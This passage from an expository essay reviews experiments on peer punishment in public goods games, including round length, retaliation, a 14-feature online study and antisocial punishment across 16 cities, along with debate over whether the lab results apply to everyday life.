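Group A gains by making its members spend more as long as group B does nothing. If B also makes its members spend more, both groups are back to an even chance and each person has lost 10 tokens.

The example also shows why theory predicts that larger groups will not spend more. A selfish member stops spending when another token would bring them less than it is worth, and ignores what it would bring the others. Each side therefore spends 25 tokens in total, whether it has one member or four. Selfish members would not pay to punish either, so the power to punish should make no difference. The extra spending that Abbink and colleagues observed means that people cooperated with their own side more than selfish players would, and that punishment strengthened this cooperation and left both sides worse off.

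Group members can enforce harmful contributions even without a rival. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the public goods game so that each contribution cost the group more than it returned. People contributed more when they could punish one another, and their groups earned less. Abbink and colleagues attributed the higher contributions to a social norm in favor of contributing, which members enforced even though everyone would have been better off if all had kept their money.

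## Whether more cooperation leaves people better off, and how far the results carry

In the standard public goods game, unlike the harmful version, every contribution makes the group richer. But punishment destroys money, so a group can contribute more and still earn less.

Each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, and at a ratio of 1:3, each token spent on punishment removes 4. If players contribute *c* tokens on average and spend *p* tokens on punishment, then

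average earnings = 20 + 0.6*c* − 4*p*.

A token of punishment therefore pays for itself only if it brings in about 6.7 more tokens of contributions. If it makes a free rider contribute 4 more tokens per round, then after one round the group has recovered 2.4 of the 4 tokens it lost, and after two rounds it is ahead. Because the cost is immediate and any gain comes later, short experiments may make punishment look worse than it is. Retaliation can reduce the gain by adding to *p* and keeping *c* from rising.

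### Ten rounds or fifty

Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) suspected that earlier experiments had ended too soon for the benefits of punishment to appear. Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, describes their test, in which 207 people played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds and knew the number in advance. Each token contributed paid 0.5 tokens to every group member, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished.

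| Effect of allowing punishment, in tokens per player per round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |
| Implied loss from punishment | 6.5 | about 1.8 |

The bottom row follows from the other two because, in a group of three, each extra token contributed adds 0.5 tokens to the group's total. In the longer game, punishment raised contributions more and destroyed much less.

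In the first ten rounds, players who expected 50 rounds already contributed more and punished less than players who expected 10, so time alone does not explain the difference. People who know they will be together for a long time may be more willing to contribute from the start. The end of the relationship also mattered, as average earnings fell sharply in round 50.

Players in most of these experiments get a new endowment every round, so a heavy fine in round one does not leave anyone with less to contribute in round two. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) point out that real groups may not recover so easily. If hunters punish a lazy companion, both the companion and the punishers have less energy for the next day's hunt, and a smaller catch may weaken everyone further. Punishment is usually heaviest in the early rounds, so this damage could build up and cancel the long-run gains. But cooperation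 may also break down if the hunters never punish.

### Thirty rounds with room for revenge

Players in the 50-round games could not knowingly retaliate, because punishers were anonymous and had only one chance to punish in each round. Engelmann and Nikiforakis asked whether the long-run gains would last if players could retaliate. They assigned 120 University of Melbourne students to three conditions, each with ten fixed groups of four.

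One set of groups could not punish. A second had a single, anonymous punishment stage. A third followed the open-ended rules of the researchers' earlier feud experiment, with fixed labels and, in theory, up to 34 punishment stages in a round.

| Averages per player per round | No punishment | Anonymous punishment | Open-ended punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, rounds 1 to 15 | 5.9 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
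| Contribution, rounds 16 to 30 | 4.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Spent on punishment, rounds 1 to 15 | – | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Spent on punishment, rounds 16 to 30 | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Earnings, rounds 1 to 15 | 23.53 | 23.55 | 23.45 |
| Earnings, rounds 16 to 30 | 22.67 | 27.69 | 24.34 |

For the first 15 rounds, punishment made almost no difference to earnings. After that, groups with anonymous punishment earned about 5 tokens more per player than groups without punishment. By the formula above, nearly two-thirds of their improvement in earnings between the two halves came from punishing less, and the rest came from contributing more.

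Groups with open-ended punishment kept their contributions up, but they cut their spending on punishment by only about a quarter. In the second half they earned 1.7 tokens more than groups without punishment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis concluded that they had no evidence that earnings with punishment rose over time relative to earnings without it, and they expected the same in longer experiments. Their data are less discouraging. Players with open-ended punishment earned 3.0 tokens less than players without punishment in the first five rounds, but 3.2 more in the last five. The advantage had disappeared in rounds 21 to 25, around the time a few players were spending heavily on feuds. Two of the ten groups accounted for most of the persistent punishment.

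The earnings gap between anonymous and open-ended punishment was not statistically significant either, so the experiment does not establish that revenge lowers earnings in the long run. Revenge does seem to make the outcome riskier. Most groups avoided long feuds, but a couple of bad ones pulled down the average.

The conditions otherwise favored punishment, because the groups were small, every member benefited equally from the project, and everyone knew exactly what the others had contributed. Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that the poor results even under these conditions may help explain why groups often leave punishment to a few people, such as the police or the head of a department.

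### Many versions of the same game

Experiments that change one or two features at a time cannot show which features matter most, or how they affect one another. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once, with 7,100 participants recruited online. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds. Some groups could chat or reward one another, and the cost and strength of punishment also varied. The researchers compared pairs of games that differed only in whether punishment was possible.

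The first wave had one game in each of 320 conditions. The second had about 8 to 12 games in each of 40 new conditions, which the researchers chose at random and registered in advance.

Groups in different games could gain different amounts from cooperation, so Alsobay and colleagues measured each group's normalized efficiency:

(actual earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) ÷ (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

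A group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything, as long as nobody punishes or rewards. In the Melbourne game, these two outcomes pay 20 and 32 tokens per player, so average earnings of 27.69 give a score of 7.69 ÷ 12, or 0.64. In the same rounds, the score is 0.36 with open-ended punishment and 0.22 with no punishment. Heavy punishment can push the score below 0, and rewards can push it above 1. The researchers excluded one game with a score of 27, in which 15 players used the chat to organize constant mutual rewards.

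| | First wave, no punishment | First wave, with punishment | Second wave, no punishment | Second wave, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of endowment contributed | 73% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Normalized efficiency | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions in both waves but lowered efficiency. The drop in efficiency was clear in the first wave and borderline significant in the second. If nobody punishes or rewards, normalized efficiency equals the share of endowments that players contribute, so the extra contributions in the first wave should have raised efficiency by about 0.07. Efficiency instead fell by 0.08, which means punishment destroyed roughly 15 percent of what groups could have gained by cooperating. The same calculation gives about 12 percent for the second wave.

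Without punishment, these groups contributed nearly three-quarters of their tokens, compared with about a quarter in Melbourne. Punishment could therefore help them less, so the average result is weak evidence about groups in which cooperation is already collapsing.

The effect also varied greatly across versions of the game. In the first wave, it ranged from a 44 percent loss of efficiency (0.78 to 0.44) to a 43 percent gain (0.56 to 0.80). Each first-wave condition had only one game, so these estimates required pooling similar conditions into 20 clusters. In the second wave, which is more reliable, the effect ranged from a 44 percent loss (0.72 to 0.40) to a 29 percent gain (0.63 to 0.81).

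Even the second range probably exaggerates how much the true effects differ, because the highest and lowest of 20 uncertain estimates are usually partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimated that real differences between conditions accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in the second wave, and chance for the rest.

Some of the variation was predictable, however. A statistical model trained on the first wave predicted how efficient groups with punishment would be in the second, and it explained 53 percent of the variation between the new games. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2 percent, and that of 500 laypeople explained 5 percent.

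To find out which features the model relied on, the researchers scrambled the data for one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling the data on communication increased the error by 60 percent. The next largest increase was 18 percent, for whether players' tokens started in their own accounts or in the common fund. The increase was 11.5 percent for the length of the game and 4.6 percent for the option to reward.

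Punishment consistently worked better when groups could communicate and when players had the option to reward. The finding on communication agrees with the smaller experiment in Valencia. Other features helped only in certain combinations. Starting the tokens in the common fund made punishment more effective if players could withdraw any amount, but less effective if they had to leave or take them all.

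In the online study, longer games improved the results of punishment only when players could chat. This is hard to reconcile with the Melbourne experiment, where players could not communicate and anonymous punishment still left them better off in later rounds. The online groups were often much larger, which may be one reason, but neither study tested this.

The fee-to-fine ratio hardly affected the predictions. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more, or that their model may have missed a real pattern. A larger fine could also have offsetting effects, because it deters more free riding but destroys more money each time someone imposes it. The finding therefore does not contradict Fehr and Schmidt's prediction that cheaper punishment raises contributions.

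One of the 14 features was whether players could find out who had punished or rewarded others. Alsobay and colleagues do not include it among the features they discuss as important for prediction or consistent in effect. But their game had no separate reply stage, so a player who wanted revenge had to wait until everyone had contributed again, as in Kamei and Putterman's delayed designs. The study therefore does not show what happens when people can retaliate immediately.

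### Where people punish cooperators

Nearly all of those participants lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the same game. The students played in fixed groups of four, with ten rounds without punishment and ten with punishment at a ratio of 1:3. The table shows seven of the cities.

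| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no clear difference in the other five. According to a news account of the Boston experiment by Dreber and colleagues, players in 13 of the 16 cities earned less on average with punishment than without it.

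People punished free riders fairly similarly across cities, but how they punished cooperators varied greatly. Herrmann and colleagues counted punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Such punishment was rare in some cities, while in others people punished cooperators as harshly as free riders. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

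Revenge seems to explain part of this. Players did not know who had punished them, but those who had just lost money punished cooperators more in the next round. The pattern was clear in seven cities and weaker in two. It resembles the "blind revenge" that Fehr and Gächter suspected in Zurich. Herrmann and colleagues also considered motives including a wish to dominate, resentment of people who seem too generous, and distrust of strangers.

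A correlation across 16 cities cannot by itself show that antisocial punishment reduces cooperation, but comparisons within cities make that effect more plausible. Among groups that had started at the same level, each additional point of antisocial punishment on average went with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower in later rounds. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment that varied how many people cooperated. More cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, so low cooperation is unlikely to cause it.

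It is harder to say why some cities had so much antisocial punishment. It was heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These countries differ in many other ways, and a sample of a few dozen students does not represent a country. The contrast between places also appears in games with only two players. In a stealing game, *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* found that antisocial punishment was about ten times as common among participants in India as among those in the United States.

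Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal sanctions complement good courts and police but are a poor substitute for them. If so, peer punishment works worst where courts and police are weakest. The review *Punishment* cites a combined analysis of experiments in 18 societies that is consistent with this. It found that punishment had larger effects on cooperation in wealthier and more trusting societies. The analysis also found signs that studies with favorable results were more likely to be published, so the published record may make punishment look more effective than it is.

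The effect of punishment can depend on the type of game, even where antisocial punishment is common. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran two games in Southern Europe. Antisocial punishment undermined cooperation in the standard public goods game. In the other game, the group's result depended on its lowest contribution, so one free rider could hurt everyone. People punished less in that game, contributed much more when they could punish, and ended up better off.

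### Whether punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory

In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Almaatouq, a researcher on the 14-feature study, warned of a "large gap" between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. Almaatouq does not offer the study's findings as advice for policymakers.

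Guala made a more fundamental criticism in *Reciprocity* (2012). On a narrow reading, the experiments measure people's willingness to pay to punish, and Guala accepted that they may be useful for this. But Guala argued that the wide reading, in which the experiments reproduce a process that keeps people cooperating in everyday life, needs evidence from outside the laboratory.

Supporters of strong reciprocity have often pointed to small egalitarian societies, but Guala found no evidence that these societies enforce cooperation through costly punishment. Historical studies suggest that communities usually solve cooperation problems with institutions that coordinate punishment, reduce the burden on those who punish, and give people reason to expect further dealings with one another.

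The alternative explanation is what Guala calls weak reciprocity, in which people protect their own interests by refusing to cooperate with those who have let them down. This works when few people are involved, they expect to keep dealing with each other, and they know how everyone has behaved. Supporters of strong reciprocity reply that modern societies often lack these conditions, so something else must sustain cooperation among strangers. Guala answers that institutions can supply these conditions.

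Much of the disagreement depends on how much people give up to punish others and whether they coordinate. The mining communities that Fehr and Gächter compared to their players punished strikebreakers together, and each person may have given up very little by staying away from someone's shop. A player who fines a free rider pays alone. The miners are good evidence that groups enforce norms, but weaker evidence that this enforcement depends on individuals who are willing to lose money.

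Barclay (2012) replied that Guala had confused the immediate causes of behavior with the reasons it evolved, a mistake Barclay also found in much of the work on strong reciprocity. For example, anger might make someone punish a stranger and end up worse off, even if the capacity for anger evolved because it usually benefited people who met often. So someone who punishes in the laboratory can be acting on a motive that matters in daily life, even if the punishment brings no benefit in the experiment. Barclay also cautioned against rejecting the wide reading too quickly.

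Another good reply is that effective punishment can be hard to see. In Melbourne, spending on anonymous punishment fell by 70 percent between the first half and the second, while contributions rose. Someone who watched only the last few rounds would have seen people cooperating and seldom punishing anyone, and might have concluded that punishment was unimportant. Anthropologists who rarely observe costly punishment could be making the same mistake. But to establish that the threat of punishment sustains cooperation, researchers would need to find that cooperation declines when the threat disappears, which is easy to test in a laboratory and very difficult in a village.

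Field experiments can at least show whether people punish when they do not know they are being studied. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite one, *Norm Enforcement in the City* (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012), which found that fear of retaliation was an important deterrent to punishing strangers who break a social norm. This is consistent with the later field experiment by Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach.

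These findings offer one explanation for Guala's observation that costly punishment is rare outside the laboratory. A person who confronts a stranger in the street lacks the anonymity that the students in Zurich had. But strangers also have little to gain from each other's future behavior. Neighbors or colleagues have more reason to enforce a norm, because they will benefit if the offender improves, but also more reason to fear a feud, because they will meet the offender again.
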